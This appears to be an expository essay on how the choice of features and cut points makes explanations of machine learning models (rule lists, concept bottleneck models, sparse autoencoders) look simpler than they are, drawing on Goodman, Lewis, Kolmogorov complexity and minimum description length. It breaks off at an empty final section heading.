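# How the choice of features makes explanations of AI models look simpler than they are

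## Feature vocabularies and how the simplicity of an explanation is counted

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph of a bird, and returns an output, such as a refusal or the bird's species. Most models contain far more fitted numbers than anyone can read, so people write explanations of them. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) defines an explanation as a simple model, visualization or text that approximates a more complex model and lies in an "interpretable feature space".

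A feature is any quantity that has a value for each input, such as an applicant's income or a score for how strongly a photograph suggests a striped wing. An explanation's feature vocabulary is the set of features it uses. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe such vocabularies as translations from the low-level data that models need into concepts that people recognize. For example, a food table may list 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams of a product, where a person would think of "high sugar content". Sokol and Flach add that the choice of vocabulary directly controls how complex the explanation is. An author can therefore shorten an explanation by finding a simpler pattern in the model or by choosing features that each express more.

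### Rule lists, concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the prediction, and a default applies if none do. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, an algorithm that finds the list with the best trade-off between errors and length on the training data and certifies that no list built from the same candidate rules does better. From records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list of three rules. They predict a new offense within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. The default is no new offense. Angelino and colleagues report that such lists come close to the accuracy of COMPAS, a proprietary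 risk score, on the same county's data. The vocabulary of sex, age intervals and intervals of prior offenses was set before the search began, because CORELS accepts only yes-or-no features.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts scores for named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds one on an ordinary image network. The CBM takes the network's activation for a photograph, which is the vector of numbers computed at one layer, and turns it into one score per concept. A linear classifier then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. The weighted scores show which concepts contributed most to a decision. In one case, the model wrongly labeled a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mostly because it had scored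 "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as present. Setting that one score to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

The third kind of explanation applies to activations themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, explain why the separate numbers in an activation, the neurons, make a poor vocabulary: a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features among directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation $a$ it computes

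$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top (a - b) + b_E), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is the value of one latent, and the matching row of $W_D$ is that latent's direction. Training minimizes the squared difference between $a$ and the reconstruction $\hat{a}$, plus a penalty on the size of the latents that pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose the width of the dictionary in advance, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) keeps this setting distinct from the number of features that the network really has, which nobody knows. De Santis and colleagues, who use SAEs to find candidate concepts, allow at most four latents per neuron. Earlier researchers went as far as 256.

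### What researchers count as simple

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) collects several counts for rules, including the number of rules, the largest number of conditions in one rule and the number of distinct concepts in them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists the total number of conditions as the typical measure for rule lists, along with the depth of a decision tree and the number of nonzero weights in a linear model. The Broward County list has three rules and five conditions in total, with at most two conditions per rule.

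Researchers who work on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) count concepts to measure how simple an explanation is. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) computes the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights from concepts to each class. A model with 200 classes and 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5.

De Santis and colleagues object that this count ties the size of the vocabulary to the number of classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts, even if the images within a class vary widely, as when pineapples appear peeled or growing in a field. They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead. For each image and class, they calculate the absolute value of every concept's contribution (its score times its weight), sort these values from largest to smallest, and count how many are needed to reach a set share of the total.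 NCC is the average of these counts. If five concepts contribute 50, 30, 16, 3 and 1, the first three make up 96 percent of the total, so the count at a 95 percent share is three.

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual count is L0, the average number of latents active per input. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it by counting the latents whose absolute value exceeds a tiny threshold and averaging over inputs. An SAE with 30,000 latents and an L0 of 50 would use an average of 50 latents to describe each activation.

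The common argument for keeping such numbers small is that human attention is limited. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) cites the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that a person can handle about seven items at once. But Miller's items were units people already knew, such as familiar words, so a concept's name counts as one item only for a reader who knows what it stands for. The paper also distinguishes the number of features a whole model uses from the number behind a single decision, which can be much smaller because different decisions may rest on different features.

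### Translation, statement and remainder

An explanation of any of these kinds has three parts. The translation is the computation that turns raw inputs or activations into values of the vocabulary's features. The statement is what the author writes with those features: the rules, the weights on concepts, the list of active latents. The remainder is the part of the model's behavior or activations that the explanation does not reproduce. Writing $f$ for the model, $t$ for the translation, $s$ for the statement and $r$ for the remainder,

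$$f(x) = s(t(x)) + r(x).$$

For an SAE, the activation replaces $f(x)$. When the outputs are labels, which cannot be subtracted, the remainder is the set of inputs on which the model and the explanation disagree.

| Explanation | Translation | Statement | Usual count | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Sorting raw values into intervals | If-then rules | Rules, conditions | None if the list itself decides; otherwise its disagreements with the model |
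| CBM | Image network and concept layer | Weights from concepts to classes | NEC, NCC | None for the CBM's own decisions; otherwise its disagreements with the original network |
| SAE | Encoder that computes the latents | Active latents, their values and directions | L0 | The difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$ |

The usual counts measure only the statement and omit the remainder and the translation. De Santis and colleagues trained a CBM to tell 200 species of birds apart. At an NCC of 5, it classified 73.7 percent of the test images correctly, while the original network classified 76.7 percent correctly. The two must therefore disagree on at least 3 percent of the images, and they may disagree on many more. Those disagreements are the remainder when the CBM is used to explain the network. The translation is a larger omission, because an 18-layer image network computes each of the five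 concepts. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that although the final layer is interpretable, "the concept prediction remains a black-box".

Some researchers report the other parts as separate numbers. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports L0 alongside reconstruction error and explained variance, which measure the remainder. *XNNTab* (2025), a method for tabular data, also covers some of the translation by attaching a rule to each learned feature and reporting the length of the rules. On one dataset, an average decision involves 19 active features. The rules average 2.4 conditions across all the datasets, so tracing one decision back to the original columns would mean checking roughly 45 conditions. Both numbers are valid counts of the same explanation, the first in learned features and the second in conditions on the original columns.

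Researchers less often measure the translation between the original data and the features, perhaps because they tend to treat choosing features as preparation. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) observes that the literature concentrates on converting data into whatever form gives a model the best performance, and calls for more work on how to define and evaluate features meant for people.

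### A loan refused for high risk

Suppose one bank refuses a loan if the applicant's income is under 20,000, and another refuses if the applicant is "high-risk". Each policy is one rule with one condition, and the count of conditions leaves out the work of checking whether the condition is met. The first bank reads the applicant's income off a form, but the second uses a model made of 200 decision trees to determine who is "high-risk". If each tree applies three yes-or-no tests in succession, the computer runs 600 tests on every applicant, adds up 200 numbers and compares the sum with a cutoff. A full tree of that depth contains seven tests, so the model can contain up to 1,400 different tests.

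Any classifier can be explained with a single condition if features can be defined freely. For example, if a feature is defined as true exactly when a model would refuse, the rule "refuse if the feature is true" reproduces the model's refusals perfectly. The number of conditions can therefore rank two explanations by simplicity only if there are limits on what may serve as a condition. One remedy is to count the definitions too, as measures of description length do when they include the bits needed to define the vocabulary.

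Complexity can also go into the remainder, the part of the model's behavior that the explanation fails to capture. Suppose the second bank told applicants that it refuses people with incomes under 20,000, and this rule matched the decisions of the 200 trees on 80 out of 100 applications. The explanation would still have one condition and the translation would be trivial, but it would be wrong about one in five applicants.

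Published work on loans contains rules similar to the "high-risk" rule. FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released data on about 10,000 applicants for credit lines secured on their homes. The first of its 23 features, ExternalRiskEstimate, is itself a summary of risk markers, according to *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023). *FasterRisk* (2022) presents short scorecards for these data on which an applicant gets two points for an ExternalRiskEstimate of at most 78 and two more for one of at most 70. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) compares the applicant's FICO score with a threshold that varies with the size of the loan, and calls the rule "very simple and easy to understand". The rule predicted well, classifying 72.2 percent of held-out applicants correctly, while a transformer, a far larger neural network,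 reached 71.5 percent from the same two inputs. But the FICO score is itself the output of another model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports from the company's own documentation that FICO fits its credit models by logistic regression on binned values of features such as debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts. That calculation is far more orderly than 200 trees, but an applicant who sees only the score cannot follow it either.

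*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) drops ExternalRiskEstimate, the FICO score, because it made explanations "more opaque", and learns two rules from the remaining features. One approves applicants with low debt and no credit inquiries in the last two years. The two rules were right 71 percent of the time on the full dataset, compared with 72.3 percent for the rule that used the FICO score. The comparison is rough because the two groups of researchers handled missing values differently, but it suggests that the FICO score added about one percentage point of accuracy.

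US law makes a similar distinction. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to name factors that the system actually scored, but not to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

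In a model made of many trees, those names don't fully explain a score, because the feature that contributes most can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. They used the same model to compare this applicant with two groups. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when the group was a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributed most when the group was people who had passed despite similar delinquencies.

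### Three questions about a short explanation

Claims that a model is interpretable often conflate three questions. These are whether the model is simple, counting everything between the raw data and the output, whether the statement is short, and whether anyone understands the translation. Lipton makes a related distinction. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Models with heavily engineered inputs are not decomposable, and Lipton notes that linear models often need such inputs to perform as well as neural networks.

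The answer to each question is yes for the income rule. The only advantage of the "high-risk" rule is that it can be stated briefly. A list of 60 rules about incomes, late payments and account ages would be tedious to read, but a loan officer could check any line against an applicant's file. A translation also does not always have to be simple to be understood. Doctors who read blood pressure from an electronic cuff seldom know how the device processes its signal, but they know what the number means, and technicians have checked such cuffs against other instruments.

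Learned features need the same sort of check. De Santis and colleagues compared their concept scores with labels from GPT-4.1, a language model that also reads images, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The bird concepts averaged 0.90, and the worst tenth of them averaged 0.79. For skin lesions the figures were 0.81 and 0.67. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, perhaps especially on medical images, so these scores measure how well two models agree about a word. Even so, the words in the skin-lesion explanations are considerably less dependable than those in the bird explanations, though both kinds of explanation are equally short at an NCC of 5.

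## Why the length of a description depends on its language

Philosophers encountered the problem of freely defined features decades before anyone had to explain a machine learning model. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Taking 2050 as the date, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colors swapped. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ about emeralds first examined after 2050.

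"Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Each hypothesis is short in one language and long in the other, although both languages describe the same emeralds. Goodman preferred "green" because people have relied on it in many past predictions and have never relied on "grue".

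### Lewis's one-axiom theory

David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) contains a more extreme case, which arose from his attempt to define a law of nature. Lewis considered all the true theories of the world, each consisting of axioms and everything that follows from them. He counted as best the theory that best balances simple axioms with information about the world, and defined the laws as the regularities in that theory. *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (Callender and Cohen, 2010) illustrates the balance with Schrödinger's equation, which is basic to quantum physics. A theory without it would either omit many truths or need a huge list of separate facts about where particles are.

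Lewis saw that a change of vocabulary can make any theory simple. Take a theory $S$, and let $F$ be true of exactly the things in worlds where $S$ holds, a world being a complete way things might have been. In such a world everything is $F$, and in any other world nothing is. The single axiom

$$\forall x\, Fx,$$

or "everything is $F$", is therefore true in exactly the worlds where $S$ is true, and it implies whatever $S$ implies. If every theory can have an axiom this short, there is no reason to give up any information for the sake of simplicity. The best theory would include every truth, and every accidental regularity would count as a law.

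$F$ works like the "high-risk" feature in the second bank's rule. The translation of $F$ contains the whole content of $S$, so to find out whether a pebble is $F$, a physicist would have to find out whether $S$ holds throughout the pebble's world. Examining the pebble alone would help little.

Lewis's answer was to restrict the vocabulary so that axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities and differences between things. He thought that physicists discover these properties together with the laws, as when they posited the "colors" of quarks to state laws about them. He conceded that defining the simplicity of a formulation remained an "unsolved and difficult problem", but thought it would be insoluble if all vocabularies were equally good.

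Callender and Cohen object that nobody could tell which properties are perfectly natural. Suppose the same regularity belongs to the best theory in two worlds, but the properties in it are perfectly natural in only one. Someone who had seen all of history, with unlimited computing power, still could not tell which world they were in, and so could not tell whether the regularity was a law. Lewis's restriction also excludes sciences such as ecology. Malthus's law, $P(t) = P_0 e^{rt}$, gives the size of a population that grows at a constant rate $r$. Applied to rabbits, it takes one line if "rabbit" is a basic word, but being a rabbit is not a perfectly natural property, and a translation into arrangements of particles would be enormously long.

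Their alternative, first published in 2009, measures simplicity relative to a chosen set of basic kinds. For example, a regularity is a law relative to the kinds of ecology if it appears in all the best systems that use those kinds. $F$ does no harm because no science uses it as a basic kind.

This is closer to how people choose features for explaining models, since nobody could show that "striped wing" is a perfectly natural property. But requiring only that a feature interest someone excludes too little. The requirement rules out $F$ but would admit the bank's one-condition rule, because a bank cares who is "high-risk". Making simplicity relative also rules out some comparisons. Backmann and Reutlinger, in *Better Best Systems*, note that on this account a theory in biological terms cannot be ranked against a theory in economic terms. Counts of rules and concepts have the same limit. The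 certificate from CORELS covers only lists built from the same candidate rules, so it could not show that three rules about age and prior offenses are simpler than three visual concepts.

Backmann and Reutlinger's main doubts concern laws with exceptions. They discuss Markus Schrenk's proposal to read "other things being equal, tigers have orange and black stripes" as a statement that lists every exception by name, starting with Bino the albino tiger. The phrase "other things being equal" abbreviates this list. In the terms used for models, the list is a remainder, and because it is abbreviated, the list's length is not counted.

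Other philosophers think the problem is milder. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018) argue in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood* that a theory of laws can deal with $F$ without natural properties or relative systems.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

Computer science has a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can matter. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, a translation of a paper from 1965, introduced a measure of information based on programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

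$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, which for this purpose is a programming language in which one can write any program. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff found independently according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), implies that for two such languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ with

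$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in $U$ that runs programs written in $V$. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter written in $V$ for $U$ programs gives the bound in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where one constant bounds the difference in shortest program length for all strings. According to the notes, the theorem does not hold for every universal machine. Some accept programs only in a wasteful format, such as a row of ones whose length encodes the program, so the overhead grows with the program's length.

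An interpreter of 100,000 bits makes little difference for a string of several billion bits, but explanations are much shorter than such a string. The Florida rule list has five conditions, and if each came from a list of 1,000 candidates, naming all five would take about 50 bits. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, but even hundreds of bits would be more than the rule list itself takes. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant bounding the difference between languages can in practice be arbitrarily large.

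This dependence is also easy to exploit. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language identical to an existing one except that one very short program makes it run a particular long program. The string that the long program prints then has a very short description. This is the computing counterpart of Lewis's $F$, with the long program hidden in the definition of the language. *LT^2C^2* (2013) concludes more generally that for any given sequence, some machine makes its complexity minimal, and calls the choice of machine a "fundamental problem" for short sequences. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* favors using only "natural" programming languages, among which the constant might stay small. This is much like Lewis's remedy, and it requires a theory of which languages are natural.

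A concept bottleneck model might explain a prediction by naming five concepts from a list of 1,000, which takes about 50 bits. To compute those concepts from a photograph, a recipient would also need the network that scores them. If that is a standard 18-layer image network, it has about 11 million weights, or 176 million bits at 16 bits each before compression. The definition of the vocabulary is then about 3.5 million times as long as the explanation.

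### Counting the vocabulary along with the message

A two-part code counts the length of both the compressed data and the instructions for decompressing it. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* calls a compression algorithm fair if the length of its result includes those instructions. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle applies the same idea to theories. According to *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, the best theory of some data minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the theory and to describe the data with the theory's help. If the data are a language, the theory is its grammar, including the dictionary. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald distinguishes an ideal form of the principle, which uses Kolmogorov complexity, from practical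 forms, which are necessary because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

For an explanation with translation $t$, statement $s$ and remainder $r$, the full length is

$$L = L(t) + L(s \mid t) + L(r \mid s, t).$$

The first term is the length of the vocabulary's definition. The other two are the lengths of the message's two parts, which are the statement in that vocabulary and the corrections wherever the statement is wrong. The income rule disagreed with the bank's 200 trees on 20 applications out of 100. Identifying those 20 takes about 69 bits per 100 applications, so the corrections soon become longer than the rule.

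The definition of a vocabulary has to be sent only once, however many messages use it. If the image network's 176 million bits are spread over a million photographs, they add 176 bits to each explanation, which is still more than the 50 bits for the concepts. Over a billion photographs, they add less than one bit. This reuse is the best argument for large learned vocabularies. Researchers have also applied description length to sparse autoencoders, which use the same dictionary for every activation at a layer. Reuse doesn't help when someone invents a feature to shorten a single rule.

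A two-part code still needs a base language for writing the definitions, and an author could choose one in which $F$ is already a basic word. People therefore have to agree on a single base language for all the explanations they are comparing, before they see any of them. Using $F$ then doesn't shorten the description, because the definition of $F$ has to contain $S$.

### A feature that removes complexity

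Some new features shorten a description even when the length of their definitions is counted. Suppose a stairwell has one light and ten switches, and flipping any switch changes whether the light is on. If the light is off when all the switches are down, it is on exactly when an odd number of them are up. Mathematicians call this function parity.

One way to describe it is as an OR of ANDs, which is a list of terms such as "switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down and ...", where the light is on if at least one term holds. Each condition in a term, such as "switch 1 is up", is called a literal. Every term has to mention all ten switches, because flipping an omitted switch would change the light while the term still held. So each term covers exactly one setting of the switches. There are 1,024 settings and half of them have an odd number of switches up, so the description needs 512 terms of 10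 literals each, or 5,120 literals.

Accepting some errors hardly helps. A list with only 100 of these terms would still have 1,000 literals and would be correct for 612 of the 1,024 settings, or about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for always predicting "off".

With parity as a feature, the description needs one literal, "parity is odd". The feature can also be defined briefly, with nine XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate takes switches 1 and 2, the second takes the first gate's output and switch 3, and so on until the ninth gate takes switch 10. The complete description has one literal and nine gates.

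The definition stays short even if the base language has no XOR gates, which compute parity for two bits. "a XOR b" means "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which takes two AND gates and one OR gate if negation is free. The definition then has 27 gates, still far fewer than 5,120 literals. With 20 switches, the OR of ANDs grows to 524,288 terms and about 10.5 million literals, while the definition needs 19 XOR gates or 57 AND and OR gates. The gap grows without limit as the number of switches increases. The invariance theorem allows this because it only compares languages in which one can write any program. An OR of ANDs cannot store an intermediate result and reuse it, which is how the chain of gates stays so short.

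Most functions allow no such saving. Suppose someone decides the light's behavior by tossing a coin for each of the 1,024 settings. There are $2^{1024}$ possible outcomes, but fewer than $2^{1014}$ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so in any fixed language fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a description that short. A feature equal to the random function would again reduce the statement to one literal, but its definition would almost certainly take about 1,000 bits. The nine XOR gates that define parity take about 110 bits, with 10 bits per gate to name its two inputs and 2 for its type. Only the parity feature removes complexity, because the random feature moves it into the definition. A person can also apply the parity feature without gates, by counting the switches that are up.

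### Simplicity among the explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply some of this theory to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internals of neural networks cause their behavior. They draw on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and call the result the "Explanatory Virtues Framework". They measure simplicity in three ways. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length in bits, and complexity, in their sense, is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

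The usual counts of rules, concepts and active latents all measure parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify the sparsity of an SAE as a measure of parsimony. They call parsimony "slippery", because it is not always clear what counts as an entity and because a very complex entity and a very simple one each add one to the count. In their rubric for methods, parsimony is a "weak form" of simplicity, and only methods that use conciseness or complexity can get the top mark.

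An explanation can be made to look more concise by moving content into the background theory it assumes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write conciseness as $|E|_B$, the length of explanation $E$ given a background theory $B$, and whatever $B$ contains isn't counted. If $B$ includes the trained concept network, five concept names take 50 bits. If $B$ includes only arithmetic, the network's weights have to go into $E$. Two researchers who don't state $B$ can therefore disagree by millions of bits about the length of the same explanation.

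Another of the virtues comes close to a two-part code. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that they sit at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $P(x \mid E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k$ is a measure of complexity. With logarithms to base 2, $-\log P(x \mid E)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the explanation's help. If $k$ is also in bits, $-hv(E)$ is the length of a two-part code, and an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total. As with conciseness, this penalizes an invented feature only if $k$ includes its definition.

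Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question. They see promise in compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a program that takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. The less computation the program needs, the simpler the explanation. Because the program has to start from the weights, giving a feature a convenient name does not by itself reduce the computation. As of 2025, researchers did not know how to obtain informative bounds this way for much larger models.

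## Cut points fixed before a rule list is learned

Most features in published rules are simpler than parity. "Age 18 to 20" takes two numbers to define, and "more than three prior offenses" takes one, but someone has to choose those numbers. Many rule learners, including CORELS, accept only yes-or-no features, so researchers first divide each numerical column into intervals, a step called discretization. The learner then looks for rules that use these intervals. Choosing the boundaries, or cut points, can be a large part of fitting a model to the data, but a count of rules or conditions doesn't include it.

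### Four ways to cut a column

Equal-width binning divides a feature's range into intervals of the same length. If ten people are aged 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 27, 35, 49 and 68, five intervals of ten years each put seven people in the first interval and nobody in the third. Equal-frequency binning puts the same number of people in every interval. For the same ten people, five intervals hold two people each, with cuts at 19.5, 21.5, 25.5 and 42. Neither method uses the outcome the researcher wants to predict.

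Another option is to keep every possible cut, one between each pair of neighboring values, which gives nine cuts for these ten people. This preserves every distinction a threshold could make, but the number of features grows quickly. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of features this produces for seven datasets. The 7 columns of a recidivism dataset became 134 yes-or-no features, the 23 columns of FICO's credit data became 1,917, and the 9 columns of a Dutch recidivism dataset became 53,890.

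Supervised methods use the labels to place cuts where the mix of outcomes changes, for example at the age where reoffending becomes less common.

A learner can turn cuts into conditions in two ways. *IMLI* (Ghosh and Meel, 2020) makes two conditions from every cut. For a column that runs from 0 to 100 with cuts at 25, 50 and 75, the six conditions are "at least 25", "at least 50", "at least 75", "under 25", "under 50" and "under 75". A value of 37.5 satisfies "at least 25", "under 50" and "under 75". Other learners treat each interval as a separate category, like a color, so a condition can only check whether a value lies in one particular interval. Expressing "at least 25" then takes three rules, one for each interval above the cut.

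### Fayyad and Irani's stopping rule

The best-known supervised method comes from a 1993 paper by Usama Fayyad and Keki Irani. It relies on entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode one label. For a set $S$ in which a fraction $p_i$ of the examples belongs to class $i$,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(S) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A half-and-half mix of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with only one class has an entropy of 0. A cut divides the $N$ examples in $S$ into $S_1$ and $S_2$, and its information gain is the resulting fall in average entropy:

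$$\mathrm{Gain} = \mathrm{Ent}(S) - \frac{|S_1|}{N}\,\mathrm{Ent}(S_1) - \frac{|S_2|}{N}\,\mathrm{Ent}(S_2).$$

The procedure sorts the column, finds the cut with the largest gain, and accepts it only if

$$\mathrm{Gain} > \frac{\log_2(N-1)}{N} + \frac{\Delta}{N},$$

$$\Delta = \log_2(3^k - 2) - \big[\,k\,\mathrm{Ent}(S) - k_1\,\mathrm{Ent}(S_1) - k_2\,\mathrm{Ent}(S_2)\,\big],$$

where $k$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of classes present in $S$, $S_1$ and $S_2$. After accepting a cut, the procedure repeats the same steps on each side. It stops wherever the best cut fails the test.

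Multiplying both sides of the test by $N$ makes the left side the number of bits that the cut saves in encoding all the labels. On the right, $\log_2(N-1)$ is the number of bits needed to specify which of the $N-1$ possible cuts it is, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe two mixes of classes instead of one. The procedure therefore accepts a cut only if it shortens a two-part code for the labels.

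Suppose 20 people took out loans and 10 of them defaulted. The best cut in the income column leaves 9 defaulters and 1 repayer below it, and 1 defaulter and 9 repayers above it. This cut saves 10.6 bits and adds 4.2 + 2.7 = 6.9 bits, so the procedure accepts it. If the one repayer in the lower group has the highest income of the ten, a second cut could separate the two classes perfectly, but it would save only 4.7 bits and add 5.0, so the procedure rejects it. The same applies to the upper group, so the column ends up with two intervals.

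The number of intervals also depends on the amount of data. With 20 borrowers, if the best cut left 7 defaulters and 3 repayers on one side and 3 defaulters and 7 repayers on the other, it would save 2.4 bits but require 8.6, so the procedure would not split the column. With 200 borrowers in the same proportions, the cut would save 23.7 bits and require 12.0, so the procedure would accept it.

Choosing cut points this way amounts to growing a decision tree on a single variable. A column with four intervals comes from a tree with three splits, so preparing ten such columns fits 30 splits to the labels before rule learning starts. To apply the finished rules, a person needs only the splits at the edges of the intervals that the rules mention, and any count of the rules' complexity should include those splits. The other splits also matter, because each one was a chance to fit noise in the training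 data. Fayyad and Irani's test penalizes each cut, but the usual count of conditions does not.

Cutting one column at a time can also destroy a pattern. Suppose people default exactly when either their income or their debt, but not both, is above the median. People with low and high incomes are then equally likely to default, so a cut at the median income alone doesn't help predict default, and neither does a cut at the median debt alone. Fayyad and Irani's procedure would probably leave both columns uncut, and no rule learner could then recover the pattern from them. Equal-frequency binning with two intervals per column would preserve the pattern, and two rules would describe it perfectly.

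### A two-condition rule in bits

Suppose a bank's rule is "refuse if income is under 20,000 and debt is over 5,000", and each column has 100 possible cuts. For each condition, the learner has to pick one of 100 cuts and one of two directions. That makes 200 options, or 7.6 bits, so the two conditions take 15.3 bits. (The choice of columns costs the same in every version of this example.)

Now suppose that someone has already divided each column into four intervals, with 20,000 as the lowest income cut and 5,000 as the highest debt cut. The learner only has to pick one of four intervals for each column, which takes 2 bits per condition and 4 bits in total. The printed rule still has two conditions and can have the same wording.

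The missing 11.3 bits are in the definitions of the intervals. A person who doesn't know the intervals needs the two cuts themselves, which again take 15.3 bits. Sending all the intervals takes more. There are 161,700 ways to choose three cuts out of 100, so each column needs 17.3 bits, and the full description takes 38.6 bits. In this case, the intervals give a shorter total only if at least four rules on the same two columns use them.

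Equal-frequency intervals need a much shorter description than intervals whose cut points were chosen to suit the labels. Anyone who has the data can reconstruct equal-frequency intervals from the instruction "divide each column into four equal groups", but no short instruction produces the other cut points without the labels.

### The age bands in the Broward County list

Researchers prepared such a vocabulary before CORELS produced its three-rule list for Broward County. ProPublica, the news organization that published the data, had sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Angelino and colleagues replaced these with five bands that are narrower for young people: 18 to 20, 21 to 22, 23 to 25, 26 to 45, and over 45. Prior offenses also enter the rules as preset ranges, such as "two to three" and "more than three".

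The researchers compiled 122 candidate antecedents from these and other features. An antecedent is the "if" part of a rule, such as "age 18 to 20 and male". A second set that also included race averaged 189 antecedents, but none of the optimal lists used race. There are about 1.8 million ways to choose three of the 122 antecedents in order, so identifying the three takes about 21 bits. It would take more bits if CORELS had also chosen the age bands, because allowing any first and last age from 18 to 69 would give 1,378 possible age ranges instead of five.

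Every age condition in the lists for Broward County concerns people under 26, the range where the researchers had made the bands finer. With ProPublica's original groups, CORELS could not have treated a 19-year-old differently from a 24-year-old.

The bands also affect the number of rules. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ten overlapping portions of the data. About seven of the resulting lists had three rules, and the rest had four. In a typical four-rule list, two consecutive rules covered people with two or three priors, the first for ages 21 to 22 and the second for ages 23 to 25. With a single band from 21 to 25, one rule would have made the same predictions. The first list in the paper has a band from 21 to 23, which matches none of the five bands, so it presumably comes from a different set of cuts.

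The list is still easy to use, because anyone can check a defendant's age and number of priors. On held-out data the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions. The difference is well within the variation between portions of the data. The list is also simple as a function of the raw columns. But the search that found it was narrower than a search for a three-rule list with free cuts, because people had already chosen the cut points.

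### Cuts taken from a tree ensemble

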